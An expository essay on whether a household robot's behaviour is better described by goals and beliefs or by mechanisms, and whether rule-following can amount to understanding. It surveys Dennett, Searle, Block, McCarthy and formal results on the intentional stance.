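# Intentional and mechanical descriptions of a robot's behaviour, and whether following mechanical rules can amount to understanding

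## One robot, two descriptions

A household robot receives the instruction "bring me the red cup", drives to the kitchen, picks up the cup and brings it back. An observer can explain this by the robot's goals and beliefs, saying that it wanted to bring the cup and knew where it was. An engineer can explain the same movements by camera readings, computations and motor currents, without mentioning wanting or knowing. Philosophers have long argued over how these two kinds of explanation are related, mostly in people and animals. The argument also applies to robots that act on ordinary sentences, whose parts people have built and can inspect. These robots also raise the question of whether a machine that turns a sentence into movements by mechanical rules understands the sentence.

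### The same half-minute, told twice

Suppose the errand takes thirty seconds. We can describe it in terms of the robot's goals and beliefs as follows. The robot hears the request and wants to fulfil it. It believes the cups are in the kitchen, so it goes there. It sees a blue cup and a red one and recognises the red one as the cup its owner meant. It reaches around a cereal box that is in the way, to avoid knocking it over, and carries the cup back to the person it believes is waiting.

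Anybody can follow that account, even someone who has never seen the inside of a robot. It also supports predictions. If someone moves the cup to the table in full view of the robot, the robot will presumably go there.

Here is a mechanical description of the household robot in *π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025). It has two six-jointed arms with a gripper on each, a wheeled base and a lift for the torso. Its controller is a vision-language-action model (VLA), a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Four cameras supply grids of pixel values, and sensors supply the joint angles. The network uses this data and the instruction to compute a short text for the next step, such as "pick up the cup". It then uses that text, three of the camera images and the joint angles to compute targets for the arms, grippers, torso and wheels. Each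 set of targets has 18 or 19 numbers, depending on the robot, and there are fifty sets a second. Simple controllers compare each target with the measured position or speed and drive the motors to reduce the difference.

Over thirty seconds, that comes to 1,500 sets of targets, or about 28,000 numbers, which the network produces in batches. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) gives an interval of half a second between batches for π0, the model that Black and colleagues built on. At that rate, the errand takes about sixty rounds of computation, each with new camera images and the same instruction.

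The mechanical account includes no wants or beliefs. It does include the words "pick up the cup", but only as a string of tokens, entries from a fixed vocabulary, that one stage of the computation outputs and the next takes as input. Anyone who calls the string the robot's plan, or says it is about the cup, is already describing the robot in terms of goals and beliefs.

Both accounts can be true of the same thirty seconds. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025) illustrate this in *Formalising the intentional stance 1* with two drawings of a robot. One shows gears inside it, and the other shows an apple as its goal and the surroundings it supposedly believes it is in. McGregor and colleagues stress that the drawings are different ways of explaining one robot's behaviour, not rival hypotheses. An engineer can trace every motor command back to the pixels without refuting the owner's claim that the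 robot went to get the cup.

The mechanism still matters to whether the owner is right. Suppose another machine plays back a recorded sequence of joint movements in a kitchen where somebody always puts the red cup on the same spot. For half a minute it may look just like the VLA robot. But if someone moves the cup ten centimetres, the gripper misses it. The mechanical description of the playback machine is still accurate, but "it knew where the cup was" now looks false, or at best like a manner of speaking. So facts about the mechanism can count against a description in terms of goals and beliefs, even though the two kinds of description are not rivals. Much of the disagreement is about how these facts count, and how much.

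### What "intentional" and "mechanical" mean

An *intentional description* of behaviour refers to goals, beliefs and other states that are about something. A *mechanical description* of the same behaviour refers only to parts, signals, program steps or network arithmetic.

The word "intentional" here comes from the philosophical term *intentionality*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* defines this as the power of minds and mental states to be about things or to represent them, and extends it to the words and pictures people use to convey their thoughts. For example, the belief that the cup is on the counter is about the cup and the counter, and a photograph of the cup is about the cup.

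Intentionality is wider than intending to do something. An intention to fetch the cup has intentionality, but so do beliefs, hopes and fears, and someone can believe that the cup is red without intending to do anything. An intentional description of the robot therefore does not imply that it acted on purpose. For example, "It took the blue cup for the red one" is an intentional description of a mistake.

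Intentional descriptions also have unusual linguistic features, which is one reason nobody can simply translate them word for word into mechanical ones. A gripper can't touch a cup that doesn't exist, but we would ordinarily say that a robot can look for one, as when its owner has forgotten that she broke the red cup yesterday. Or suppose the red cup is the oldest cup in the house. A gripper touching the red cup is then also touching the oldest cup, but a robot looking for the red cup isn't necessarily looking for the oldest one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws the same contrast between kicking a man, which doesn't depend on what he is called, and believing something about him, which can.

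"Mechanical" covers several levels of description. When the gripper closes on the cup, a physicist can describe currents, torques and the friction between rubber and glaze. An electronics engineer can describe voltages in the processor, and a programmer can describe the loop that reads the cameras, runs the network and sends out the targets. Someone who studies the trained network can describe multiplications and additions over its parameters, the numbers that are adjusted during training rather than chosen by a programmer. Most recent VLAs have between three and seven billion parameters, according to *Vision-Language-Action Models*, a survey of the field by Kadam and Parsa (2026). All of these accounts are mechanical in the sense used here, and they can all be true at once.

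Computer scientists are used to describing a system at several levels. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* describes levels running from a system's specification through algorithm, source code and machine code to physical execution. Each level can usually be implemented in many ways at the level below, so the same algorithm can run as different programs on different chips. The remark that a robot "only follows rules" is therefore vague, because a law of physics, a line of code and a regularity in five billion trained numbers are hardly rules in the same sense.

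The top rung of that ladder, above the specification, is "intention". This is the intention of the customers and users who want a system that does a certain job, not the machine's. Talk about robots can easily obscure whose intention is meant. In *π0.7*, a paper on a later household model in the same line, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) write that short text instructions convey "the high-level intent of the task", and on neighbouring pages they describe the joint commands that the network outputs. The intent there is most naturally that of whoever gives the instruction. Similarly, "The goal is to bring the cup" can report what the owner wants, what the builders designed the robot to do, or what the robot itself wants. Only the last is an intentional description of the robot, and it is the one in dispute.

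### Three things people call understanding

When the robot comes back with the right cup, its owner may well say "it understood me". She could mean at least three things. The labels for them are original to this report.

*Practical understanding* is responding correctly to an instruction across a wide range of wordings and situations. A robot has it to the extent that it also succeeds with "fetch the red mug" and "not the blue one, the other one", in a strange kitchen, or with the cup half hidden behind a box. One success is little evidence of it, as the example of the playback machine shows. A robot that reaches for the right cup but drops it has responded to the words and failed at the task, so Black and colleagues separately measure how often their robot selects the object named in a command and how often it puts that object in the right place.

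*Semantic understanding* is having internal states that mean, for the system itself, what the words mean. The difficult part is "for the system itself". A drawer label that reads "cups" means cups to the people who open the drawer, not to the drawer itself. If the robot understands semantically, something in it is about cups even if no engineer ever interprets it that way.

*Conscious understanding* is the experience of grasping a meaning, such as when a muddled sentence suddenly makes sense. Philosophers disagree about what this experience consists of, even in humans. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Cognitive Phenomenology* describes a sceptical view that thinking has no experience of its own, and that people notice only the inner speech and mental images that accompany a thought. *The Role of Consciousness in Grasping and Understanding*, by contrast, argues that consciousness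 offers the most promising explanation of what grasping is.

Suppose the robot has fetched the right cup several hundred times, in several kitchens, following requests worded in many ways. The owner says that it understands her. Her brother, who has studied the network, says that it doesn't: the word "cup" goes in as a number, the number leads to certain movements, and the number stands for cups only because people trained the network on their own words. She means practical understanding and he means semantic understanding, so they may both be right. A neighbour thinks the brother is too strict. In her view, some of the robot's states really are about cups, but it has no conscious experience. She can consistently say that it has semantic understanding but not conscious understanding.

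The robot can instead lack practical understanding. If its gripper motors burn out, it will fetch nothing until somebody repairs them. It presumably still has whatever semantic understanding it had before, much as a person with both arms in plaster still understands a request for a cup.

Some philosophers would object to separating practical from semantic understanding. Queloz and Beckmann (2026), in *Why We Care About Understanding*, report that Robert Brandom takes understanding to be nothing more than practical mastery, and that Philipp Koralus thinks competence is the part of the notion worth caring about. Queloz and Beckmann disagree, arguing that competence is a property of behaviour, while understanding is a property of how a mind is organised. People care about understanding largely because it is a clue to competence. We usually see only a small part of what someone can do, often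 under routine conditions, and have to guess how they will cope with the rest. (By understanding, Queloz and Beckmann mean a mental model of how a domain fits together, which is not quite semantic understanding as defined above, but they draw the distinction in much the same place.) Their distinction seems worth keeping even for someone who sides with Brandom, because separate labels do no harm if practical and semantic understanding go together in every robot, while a single label would hide any case where they don't.

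Much of the disagreement over machine understanding is probably verbal. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces many such disagreements to different assumptions about whether understanding is observable competence or requires internal models of the world. Agreeing on definitions would still leave a real disagreement about which of these things can exist without the others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* mentions two possibilities for those who don't tie understanding to consciousness. A running program might understand without being conscious, and a sophisticated robot might have desires, beliefs and the consciousness of a dog without understanding human language. If the dog-like robot is possible, showing that the cup robot has goals and beliefs would not show that it understands "bring me the red cup".

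### Two questions

There are therefore two questions to ask about the robot, and an answer to one doesn't settle the other.

An intentional description such as "It wants the cup" might be true because of something inside the robot, or because it predicts well what the robot will do, as Daniel Dennett's idea of the *intentional stance* suggests. Or it might never be more than a convenient figure of speech. Philosophical arguments about what goals and beliefs are bear directly on which of these is right. Mathematics can establish which patterns of behaviour fit a description in terms of goals, and whether they fit only one such description. Experiments on people can show when observers describe a robot this way, but not whether the observers are right. Studies of the robot's network also matter, for the reason the playback machine illustrates.

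Philosophers disagree about whether the mechanical process that turns a sentence into movement can itself be understanding. Much of the argument has come from thought experiments, especially John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook, without understanding them. There is also disagreement about whether cameras and hands would make a difference. Researchers can study existing robots to see what the process consists of, and can measure practical understanding with tests that alter the instruction. To find signs of semantic understanding, they have to look inside the network for states that track the cup and affect what the robot does, and then argue about whether those states mean anything to the robot. Conscious understanding is the hardest to test for, because neither a fetched cup nor a pattern of numbers in a network directly measures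 experience.

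## Arguments about when a machine has goals and beliefs

Engineers were ascribing purposes to machines long before anyone built a robot that could fetch a cup. During the Second World War, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. They wrote a short paper with the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth about what it is for anything, living or not, to act for a purpose. In *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Pickering traces that paper to their work on the device.

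### Purpose as feedback

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) studied objects only from the outside, by relating what they do to what happens to them. They called behaviour purposeful if an observer can interpret it as directed at a final condition, in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with something else. A clock runs in an orderly way, but its behaviour isn't purposeful because it isn't moving towards any such condition. A gun can serve a purpose but has none of its own, since its owner can also fire it at random. They argued that a torpedo that homes in on a ship does have its own purpose, because signals from the ship correct its course whenever it strays.

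Engineers call this kind of correction *negative feedback*, and the controllers in the household robot's joints use it too. Suppose a joint is at 30 degrees and should be at 40, an error of 10 degrees. A controller that moves the joint by half the remaining error at each step cuts the error to 5 degrees, then to 2.5, and so on. One that moves it by two and a half times the error overshoots by 15 degrees, then by 22.5 in the other direction, and the joint swings more and more widely. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed that when patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain, lift a glass of water to their mouths, their hands swing in much the same way and spill the water. Thinking of people and torpedoes in the same terms led them to suggest that the cerebellum controls the feedback in voluntary movements, a hypothesis that physiologists could test.

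Their definition is broad, though. By this standard, each of the household robot's twelve arm joints has a purpose, even before anyone has asked the robot for a cup.

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, the philosopher Richard Taylor (1950) argued that the definition admitted far too much. He pointed out that an object standing still among moving ones counts as behaving, since its relation to its surroundings changes. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a definite correlation with an event, so it would seem to have had a purpose. The definition also excludes some cases of searching. A robot looking for a cup that its owner broke yesterday has a goal if any machine does, but no signals from the cup guide it.

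In *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*, Rosenblueth and Wiener responded to Taylor's objections to their work. They were willing to call even a weighted roulette wheel purposeful, and they held that an observer should be able to recognise a purpose from the act itself, without studying the structure of the thing that acts. Taylor proposed that behaviour is purposeful only if the agent desires something and believes, perhaps without being aware of it, that the behaviour will help to bring it about. This definition excludes clocks, and it requires us to decide whether a torpedo has beliefs before we can say whether it has a purpose.

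### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Daniel Dennett asked when it is useful to talk of beliefs at all. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he imagined someone trying to predict the next move of a computer she is playing at chess. She could take the *physical stance* and use the laws of nature to trace the effects of her input from the machine's current physical state to its move. This is possible in principle, but would take an absurd amount of work. She could take the *design stance* and follow the program, assuming that every part works as designed, but the best chess computers of 1971 were already too complicated for even their designers to predict this way. So she takes the *intentional stance*, as she would with a human opponent, and asks which move would be best for the computer, given its goals and information.

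The owner of the household robot might use any of these stances. She uses the physical stance when she says "it won't come, the battery is flat", the design stance when she expects the gripper to stop closing once a force sensor reaches its limit, and the intentional stance when she expects the robot to turn left into the kitchen because the cups are there. She has little choice but to use the intentional stance for that last prediction, since the errand involves about 28,000 numbers and she can't compute any of them.

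Predicting a machine's behaviour from goals and beliefs is riskier than predicting it from the design. A prediction from the design goes wrong when something breaks. A prediction from goals and beliefs can also go wrong when every part works but the design is poor, because it rests on the assumption that the machine will do the sensible thing. Dennett noticed that when such predictions fail, people usually keep that assumption and revise the beliefs or goals instead. If the robot reaches for a reflection of the cup, we say that it believed the cup was there. If it stops halfway to the kitchen, we could say that it wanted to save its battery. With enough ingenuity, one could do this for ever, and then the intentional stance would yield no predictions. Dennett replies that people eventually give up and look for a pattern in the design, as they sometimes do even with another person, but he gives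 no rule for when they should. Mathematical versions of the intentional stance are attempts to state how tightly behaviour restricts the choice of goals.

In 1971 Dennett thought it was misplaced to worry about whether a computer *really* has beliefs. He defined an intentional system as anything whose behaviour we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Calling the beliefs "belief-analogues" would not change any prediction. Treating a machine as an intentional system is a practical decision, neither right nor wrong in itself. The same person can treat it as a rational opponent when she plays against it, as a program when she improves it, and as hardware when she repairs it.

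### Thermostats and the knowledge level

In "Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines" (1979), John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, argued that ascribing a belief to a machine is legitimate when it gives the same information about the machine as it would about a person. It is useful when it helps someone to understand the machine's structure or behaviour, or to repair or improve it. In his simplest example, a thermostat can believe that the room is too cold, too hot or all right, and its goal is for the room to be all right. It has no beliefs about the weather outside or about its own beliefs.

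John Searle dismissed the idea that a thermostat could believe anything. In *Comments on Searle's "Minds, Brains and Programs"*, McCarthy (1980) replied that he had never meant that all machinery has beliefs, and gave telephones, light switches and calculators as examples of machines that don't. He held that belief is worth ascribing to a system only when it is the best way to express what somebody knows about it, which is only sometimes true of thermostats. His example is telling a child that holding a candle under the thermostat will fool it into thinking the room is too hot, so it will turn off the furnace. She already knows what fooling someone means, so she learns what to expect without learning any engineering. McCarthy compared the thermostat to the numbers 0 and 1. A number system is better for including them, although nobody would need one just to count sets with one member or none.

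The best way to express something depends on who is expressing it. An electrician can say just as briefly that a metal strip bends in the heat and breaks a circuit, so attributing a belief to the thermostat tells her nothing more. By McCarthy's standard, the thermostat has beliefs for some purposes and not for others. This is awkward for anyone who thinks that having beliefs is a fact about the thermostat. The cup robot is a better candidate for having beliefs, because nobody can say briefly, in mechanical terms, where it will go next.

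In "The Knowledge Level" (1982), the computer scientist Allen Newell added a level to those at which engineers describe a computer, directly above the program. At this level, the system is an agent with a body, goals, possible actions, and knowledge. Under the *principle of rationality*, the law that connects them, an agent selects an action if it knows that the action will lead to one of its goals.

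If the robot's goal is to get the red cup, and it knows the cup is in the left-hand cupboard, an observer can predict that it will open that cupboard. The observer doesn't need to know whether the robot stores the location as a sentence, a map or a set of trained numbers. Newell admitted that such predictions are often incomplete. If two routes to the kitchen would both do, the principle of rationality doesn't determine which one the robot will take, and the observer has to look at the program, one level down. He still thought that the knowledge level was as real as the program level, and not just a manner of speaking.

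### Whether a useful description is a true one

In *Dennett on Intentional Systems* (2011), Stephen Stich explains that Dennett's definition of an intentional system covers any object whose behaviour we can usefully predict by assuming that it will behave rationally, whether or not it really has beliefs. A critic of Dennett can argue that successfully predicting a robot's behaviour this way doesn't make its beliefs real, just as sailors can navigate by supposing that the stars are fixed to a rotating sphere without making the sphere real.

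Bridewell (2022), in *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems*, discusses AlphaGo, the program that played Go against the champion Lee Sedol. People say that AlphaGo wanted to win and believed that certain points were the best places for its stones, and Lee could predict its moves only by thinking of it as a rational opponent. According to Bridewell, however, nothing in the program's structure corresponds to these states, and describing it so loosely hides how little has been explained. The claim that nothing corresponds seems too strong, because AlphaGo estimated its chances of winning from a position and used the estimate to choose moves. But Bridewell also argues that one such correspondence isn't enough. For example, a program might register surprise when a toaster that it has recorded as plugged in makes no toast. It would then have one feature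 of belief but lack others, such as how firmly a belief is held and which further beliefs it supports.

Dennett gave a fuller answer in "True Believers" (1981). We could predict that a lectern will stay put by saying that it wants to be where it is and believes it is already there. The prediction would be correct, but we could make it without mentioning wants or beliefs, so it gives us no reason to ascribe them to the lectern.

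How useful it is to treat something as a believer also depends on how clever the observer is. *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (beim Graben, 2018) quotes a thought experiment Dennett used to address this problem. In it, Martians can follow every particle on Wall Street and predict the closing share prices days ahead, without ever thinking of anyone as a buyer or a seller. If being a believer only meant being convenient to treat as one, people would be believers to each other but not to the Martians. Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing patterns that are objectively there. They could predict every movement of a broker's fingers as he orders some shares by telephone. But he could have placed the same order through countless other movements, with the same effect on the market, and someone who tracks only particles doesn't see what these have in common.

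In "Real Patterns" (1991), Dennett made the idea of a pattern more exact by proposing that data contain one if they can be described more briefly than by listing every item, even if nobody has found the shorter description. His main illustration was the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each on or off. At each tick, a cell will be on if exactly three of its neighbours were on, keep its state if exactly two were, and be off otherwise. Five cells in the right arrangement make a "glider", a shape that reappears one cell further along the diagonal every four ticks. Using the rule to find where the glider will be after 400 ticks means working out at least the 25 cells in and around it at each tick, or 10,000 in all. Someone who recognises the glider can divide 400 by four and predict that it will be 100 cells away, if nothing gets in its way. Someone who knew only the rule, which doesn't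 mention gliders, would miss this pattern.

The description "It's going for the red cup" is similarly useful for the robot. It leaves out nearly all of the 28,000 numbers, but we can use it to predict where the gripper will end up, even if the owner moves the cup. A Martian could calculate the numbers for each position of the cup separately and never notice that the gripper always ends up at the same object.

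Dennett also accepted the odd consequence that two observers can pick out different patterns in the same behaviour, one simpler and the other more accurate, and there may be no further fact about which of them has found what the system really believes. He compared beliefs to an object's centre of gravity, which is not a part anyone could remove, though statements about it can be true. Philosophers such as Jerry Fodor require more than a pattern. For Fodor, a belief is a particular state inside the believer that helps to cause its behaviour, so a pattern in the behaviour is at most evidence of a belief. The Game of Life shows that a pattern can be real without being an extra ingredient, but this doesn't settle the disagreement, because storms are also real patterns and nobody concludes from this that they have beliefs.

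Beim Graben tests Dennett's view on something much simpler than a robot. Physicists floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field, and the spheres assembled themselves into snakes. When a plastic bead stuck to one end of a snake, the snake swam, picked up loose spheres, and grew longer and faster. People who saw it found it hard not to think of it as hungry, even though the laws of mechanics, electromagnetism and fluid flow account for its behaviour completely. Dennett had written that a true believer is simply a system whose behaviour the intentional strategy reliably predicts. Beim Graben thinks Dennett needs a further condition, because the strategy can work for the wrong reasons. But it isn't obvious that the strategy works here at all, since the snake's course is erratic and saying that it hunts predicts little more than that it picks up the spheres it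 meets.

### Goals of its own, and a machine that looks up every answer

Searle instead held that people and some animals have *intrinsic* intentionality, meaning that their beliefs and desires really exist in them whatever anyone says about them, while a machine has only *as-if* intentionality. Hauser (1994), in *Acting, Intending, and Artificial Intelligence*, quotes his example of water, which we can describe as trying to get to the bottom of a hill by ingeniously seeking the easiest way down, though we don't mean this literally. Searle thought we should not mean it literally about computers either, because almost anything behaves as if it had a mind for some purpose or other, and we would then have to say that everything is mental.

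Hauser doesn't think it follows that everything has a mind. He compares "DOS recognised the print command" with "DOS maliciously erased my files because it hates me", where DOS is his computer's operating system. Only the second sounds like a figure of speech. If we already distinguish such cases among machines by how closely their behaviour resembles the real thing, we can accept the first sentence without saying that water has plans. This answers that worry, but it doesn't show that Searle's distinction is unreal, because something could behave very much as if it recognised things without recognising anything.

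Dennett attacked the distinction itself in "Evolution, Error, and Intentionality" (1987). Suppose someone wants to hibernate until the twenty-fifth century and builds a robot to carry her capsule, find energy and avoid danger. The robot has to make plans she never thought of. Searle would say these are not really the robot's own goals, because all its aims come from hers. Dennett argued that natural selection shaped human brains because they helped to copy genes, so if the robot's origin means its goals aren't its own, ours aren't our own either. Searle can answer that natural selection has no aims, so people didn't get their goals from it the way the robot got its goals from its builder. He also thinks people know from their own conscious experience that they have beliefs and desires, but can't check in this way whether a robot has them.

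Ned Block's "Psychologism and Behaviorism" (1981) makes an objection that doesn't rely on consciousness. It imagines programmers listing every sensible conversation possible within an hour and storing the list in a machine. Whenever someone types a remark, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but Block thought it had no more intelligence than a toaster, because the people who wrote the list had done all the thinking.

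The same method would work for a robot. The playback machine from the kitchen has, in effect, a table with a single entry, and it fails when someone moves the cup. A complete table would have an entry for every series of sensor readings that could occur during the errand, so a robot using it would never fail in that way. That robot would have the same description at Newell's knowledge level as one that worked out what to do. If it wants and knows nothing, as Block's argument suggests, then having goals and beliefs must require more than predictable and successful behaviour.

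Nobody could build Block's lookup machine. Even a camera with only a hundred pixels, each either black or white, could produce 2<sup>300</sup> (about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>) different sequences of three images, while the observable universe contains about 10<sup>80</sup> atoms. Block accepted this, but he needed the machine to be possible only in principle, because he was arguing against the claim that intelligence consists in a capacity for the right behaviour. Someone who makes the weaker claim that behaviour is good *evidence* of goals and beliefs can accept his conclusion. Any machine that fits in a kitchen and copes with thousands of different situations must be doing something other than looking up the answers. This argument doesn't establish which other processes would count as having a belief.

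### One brick, then two

Kopp and Gärdenfors, in *Attention as a Minimal Criterion of Intentionality in Robots*, proposed an answer to that after working with R1, a real robot that Kopp built. R1 had an arm that moved from side to side above a conveyor belt and a gripper that could move up and down and turn. A camera on the arm watched the belt, and a small program moved the arm towards whatever object appeared. A second camera, beside the gripper, saw only a small region. When a brick entered that region, another program compared the image with stored views of the brick, each paired with an angle for turning the wrist, and then closed the gripper. The two vision systems had no electronic connection. The second could respond to the brick only because the first had brought the arm to the right place.

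When there was one brick on the belt, R1 usually picked it up, whatever the brick's speed and angle. If someone pushed the brick aside, the arm and gripper adjusted, and Kopp and Gärdenfors say that the robot then looked particularly intentional. An observer would naturally say that it wanted the brick. When there were two bricks, R1 often got neither. The arm moved towards one and then the other, apparently at random, because the image of each brick triggered its own response and nothing in the robot selected one brick as the target.

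They concluded that R1 had no goals, and that a robot has a minimal form of intentionality only if it can pay attention. A robot that sees must be able to identify the relevant objects, select one, direct its sensors towards it, and keep them there. They argue that this requires an internal representation that links the object's different appearances and persists when the object is briefly out of sight. They compare it to a cat waiting outside a mousehole. A snake, on their account, strikes by sight or by sensing heat, then tracks the bitten mouse by smell alone, even if the mouse has died in front of it, and finds the mouse's head by touch. They conjecture that two mice would confuse a snake, but they had not tested this.

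Their criterion requires more than feedback, which R1 had plenty of, and more than successful prediction in familiar conditions. An experimenter can test whether a machine meets it by putting a second object in the scene. With the second object there, "It wants that brick" no longer predicts what R1 does, and the stored responses explain why the description had seemed true before.

Still, failing with two bricks is weak evidence that R1 wanted neither. A person who tries to catch two balls at once may miss both. Another simple rule, such as always going for the nearest brick, might also have helped R1 do better without giving it anything like an idea of a particular object. Covering the chosen brick for a second would be a better test. To keep pursuing that brick while only the other is visible, a robot would need some record of what it saw earlier as well as the current image.

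Kopp and Gärdenfors go further and say that no set of stimulus-response rules could identify and select an object in a changing environment. Block's table is a counterexample, at least in principle, if a "stimulus" can be the whole series of images so far. Their argument supports only the weaker claim that a robot of practical size needs an internal state that keeps track of the object. A sceptic like Searle could accept this and still ask what makes that state *about* the brick for R1, rather than a useful signal that engineers interpret as being about the brick.

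### Raising an arm

Searle held that a person raises her arm, as opposed to having it go up, when her intention causes the movement. Hauser points out that we draw much the same distinction for robots. We say the household robot raised its arm if its program moved the arm to flip a light switch, but not if a technician lifted the arm to check its alignment or a short circuit jerked it upwards. So either robots have intentions, or something other than intention separates acting from merely moving.

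We even distinguish what a robot is trying to do from what it brings about by accident. Suppose a robot turns on a light, which alerts a prowler. The robot alerted the prowler, but it was only trying to turn on the light. Bridewell describes a similar case, in which someone reaching for a book knocks over a coffee cup, and cites Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an action is intentional *under a description*. The action is intentional as reaching for the book, but not as spilling the coffee. Hauser suggests a way to find the right description for a machine. His computer started his printer by sending an electric signal east, where the printer stood. If he moved the printer to the west side, the computer would still start it, so it started the printer on purpose but didn't send the signal east on purpose.

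Keith Gunderson replied that such machines do act, but that this only shows that acting doesn't require a mind. Hauser thinks their behaviour is at least grounds for presuming that they have mental states, and that our feeling that machines aren't conscious is too weak to overturn this presumption. Gunderson's position still seems defensible. The technician, the short circuit and the program are different causes, and that difference is in the robot whether or not anyone interprets it, but this leaves open the original question of whether the program's contribution should be called an intention.

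### Whether the descriptions compete

A complete mechanical explanation might seem to leave nothing for goals and beliefs to explain. In *The Conceivability of Mechanism*, Malcolm argues that an everyday explanation, such as that a man is climbing a ladder to inspect the roof, would compete with a complete explanation of his movements in terms of his nervous system, if we had one. He reasons that if the state of the man's nerves is enough to make his limbs move as they do, his limbs would move that way whether or not he wanted to inspect the roof, so that desire isn't why he is climbing.

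This assumes that we could take away the wanting and leave the nerves unchanged. We can't if his wanting to inspect the roof consists in how his nervous system is organised. The glider is a simpler example. The rule for single cells determines everything on the grid, and it is still true that a distant cell came on because a glider reached it. The two explanations are compatible because the glider isn't an additional force acting on the cells. Likewise, an engineer who traces the robot's movements back to its cameras may be finding out what wanting the cup consists in for this machine.

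That much seems right, and it removes one reason for denying that robots have goals, but it gives no positive reason for saying they do. Suppose the robot finds the cup wherever its owner puts it and keeps track of it when someone walks in front, and an engineer has found the internal state that makes this possible. Dennett would say the owner is reporting an objective pattern when she says the robot wants the cup. Kopp and Gärdenfors would agree that it has goals, at least in a minimal sense. Searle would say it only behaves as if it had goals, and he could accept all the engineer's findings.

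## Mathematical results on goal descriptions and mechanisms

Dennett gave no rule for when to stop revising a machine's supposed beliefs and goals. For simplified machines, mathematics can show how much room for revision there is. McGregor and colleagues show that a theorist who knew how a robot would respond to every possible series of inputs would still find far too many goals and beliefs that fit those responses.

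### An imagined world with a hidden signal

In this framework, time passes in steps, and the robot has a finite set of possible sensor readings and a finite set of possible actions. Its policy, π, gives the probability of each action at the next step. The robot may behave differently after it takes an action *a* and receives a reading *s*, so McGregor and colleagues treat its behaviour from then on as a new policy, π′. The framework leaves out the mechanism that produces the actions, such as gears, a program or a network. Any goal that fits a robot with Block's lookup table therefore also fits one that computes the same actions.

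The theorist then imagines an environment, ε, that receives the robot's actions and returns sensor readings. At each step it also produces a signal that the robot never receives, which is either ⊤ (success) or ⊥ (nothing). The theorist supposes that the robot is trying to make success happen at least once. If P(π, ε) is the probability that it does, then ε is a *permissible* description of the robot when no other policy ρ would do better:

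P(ρ, ε) ≤ P(π, ε) for every policy ρ.

The imagined environment represents both the robot's goal, because it determines what counts as success, and its beliefs, because it determines what each action leads to. It needn't resemble the kitchen the robot is actually in.

Suppose a robot choosing between two cupboards always opens the left one. In one imagined environment, the robot succeeds if it finds the red cup, which is in the left cupboard with probability 0.8 and in the right one with probability 0.2. A robot that opened the left cupboard with probability *p* would succeed with probability 0.2 + 0.6*p*, which is highest when *p* is 1. We can therefore say that the robot wants the cup and believes it is probably on the left. But we can equally say that the robot wants to avoid the cup and believes it is probably on the right. We can infer a robot's goals from its behaviour only if we already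 know its beliefs, and we can infer its beliefs only if we already know its goals.

### A goal for everything

Every policy has at least one permissible description. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 2*, define a "doom" environment that never gives the success signal. Every policy succeeds there with probability 0, so every policy is optimal. It is therefore permissible to describe a roulette wheel as having a goal and believing that nothing it does will affect whether it achieves that goal.

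That description is trivial because it fits everything. A stricter requirement is that ε *specify* π, meaning that π is the only optimal policy. Anyone who knew the goal and beliefs could then work out exactly what the robot would do. McGregor and colleagues prove that some environment specifies a given policy if and only if that policy is deterministic, meaning it never leaves an action to chance.

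A random policy can't be uniquely best in any environment. Suppose a robot opens the left cupboard with probability 0.7 and the right one with probability 0.3. Its chance of success is 0.7 times the chance if it always opened the left cupboard, plus 0.3 times the chance if it always opened the right one. This average can't be higher than both of those chances, so at least one of the two fixed policies does at least as well as the random one.

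McGregor and colleagues show that every deterministic policy π has such an environment by constructing one. At each step, the environment gives the success signal with probability 3/4, as long as the robot has always done what π would do. After any other action, it turns into the doom environment. A robot that follows π goes *n* steps without success with probability (1/4)<sup>*n*</sup>, which approaches zero as *n* grows, so it is certain to succeed eventually. A robot that departs from π at the third step gets only three chances, and fails with probability 1/64.

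The playback machine, which repeats a recorded series of movements, is deterministic, so the theorem applies to it. It behaves exactly as if it wanted to succeed and believed that any departure from those movements would make success impossible. This description still fits when someone has moved the cup and the gripper closes on nothing. McGregor and colleagues suspect that attributing such a belief will rarely, if ever, help explain a real agent. They admit that their framework has no way to rank one permissible description above another, and they call the result "in a sense a 'no-go theorem'". We can't identify agents by checking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal.

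### Updating the beliefs

Beliefs ought to change with the evidence, and one might hope that this would rule out the sillier descriptions. If the robot's memory is unlimited, it rules out none of them. Suppose that π is optimal for ε, and the robot then takes action *a* and receives reading *s*. McGregor and colleagues prove that the new policy, π′, is optimal for

ε′ = ε • (*a*, (*s*, ⊥)),

where the dot stands for updating by Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence. The update takes account of the action and the reading, and also assumes that success has not just occurred.

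This assumption is odd, because the robot never receives the signal and may have already succeeded. McGregor and colleagues explain it with an example much like this one. With probability 0.9, a robot's first step succeeds and takes it into room X, where only button A would produce another success. Otherwise the step fails and takes it into room Y, where only button B would produce a success. The robot can't tell the rooms apart. By ordinary updating, it is probably in room X, which favours button A. But if its goal is to succeed at least once, pressing A leaves its chance at 0.9, while pressing B raises it to 1. The robot should act as if it hadn't succeeded yet, because its choice matters only in that case. McGregor and colleagues call this "value-laden filtering", since the goal affects how the beliefs change. The theorist can recover ordinary updating by describing the same robot differently,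 so that success can happen only once.

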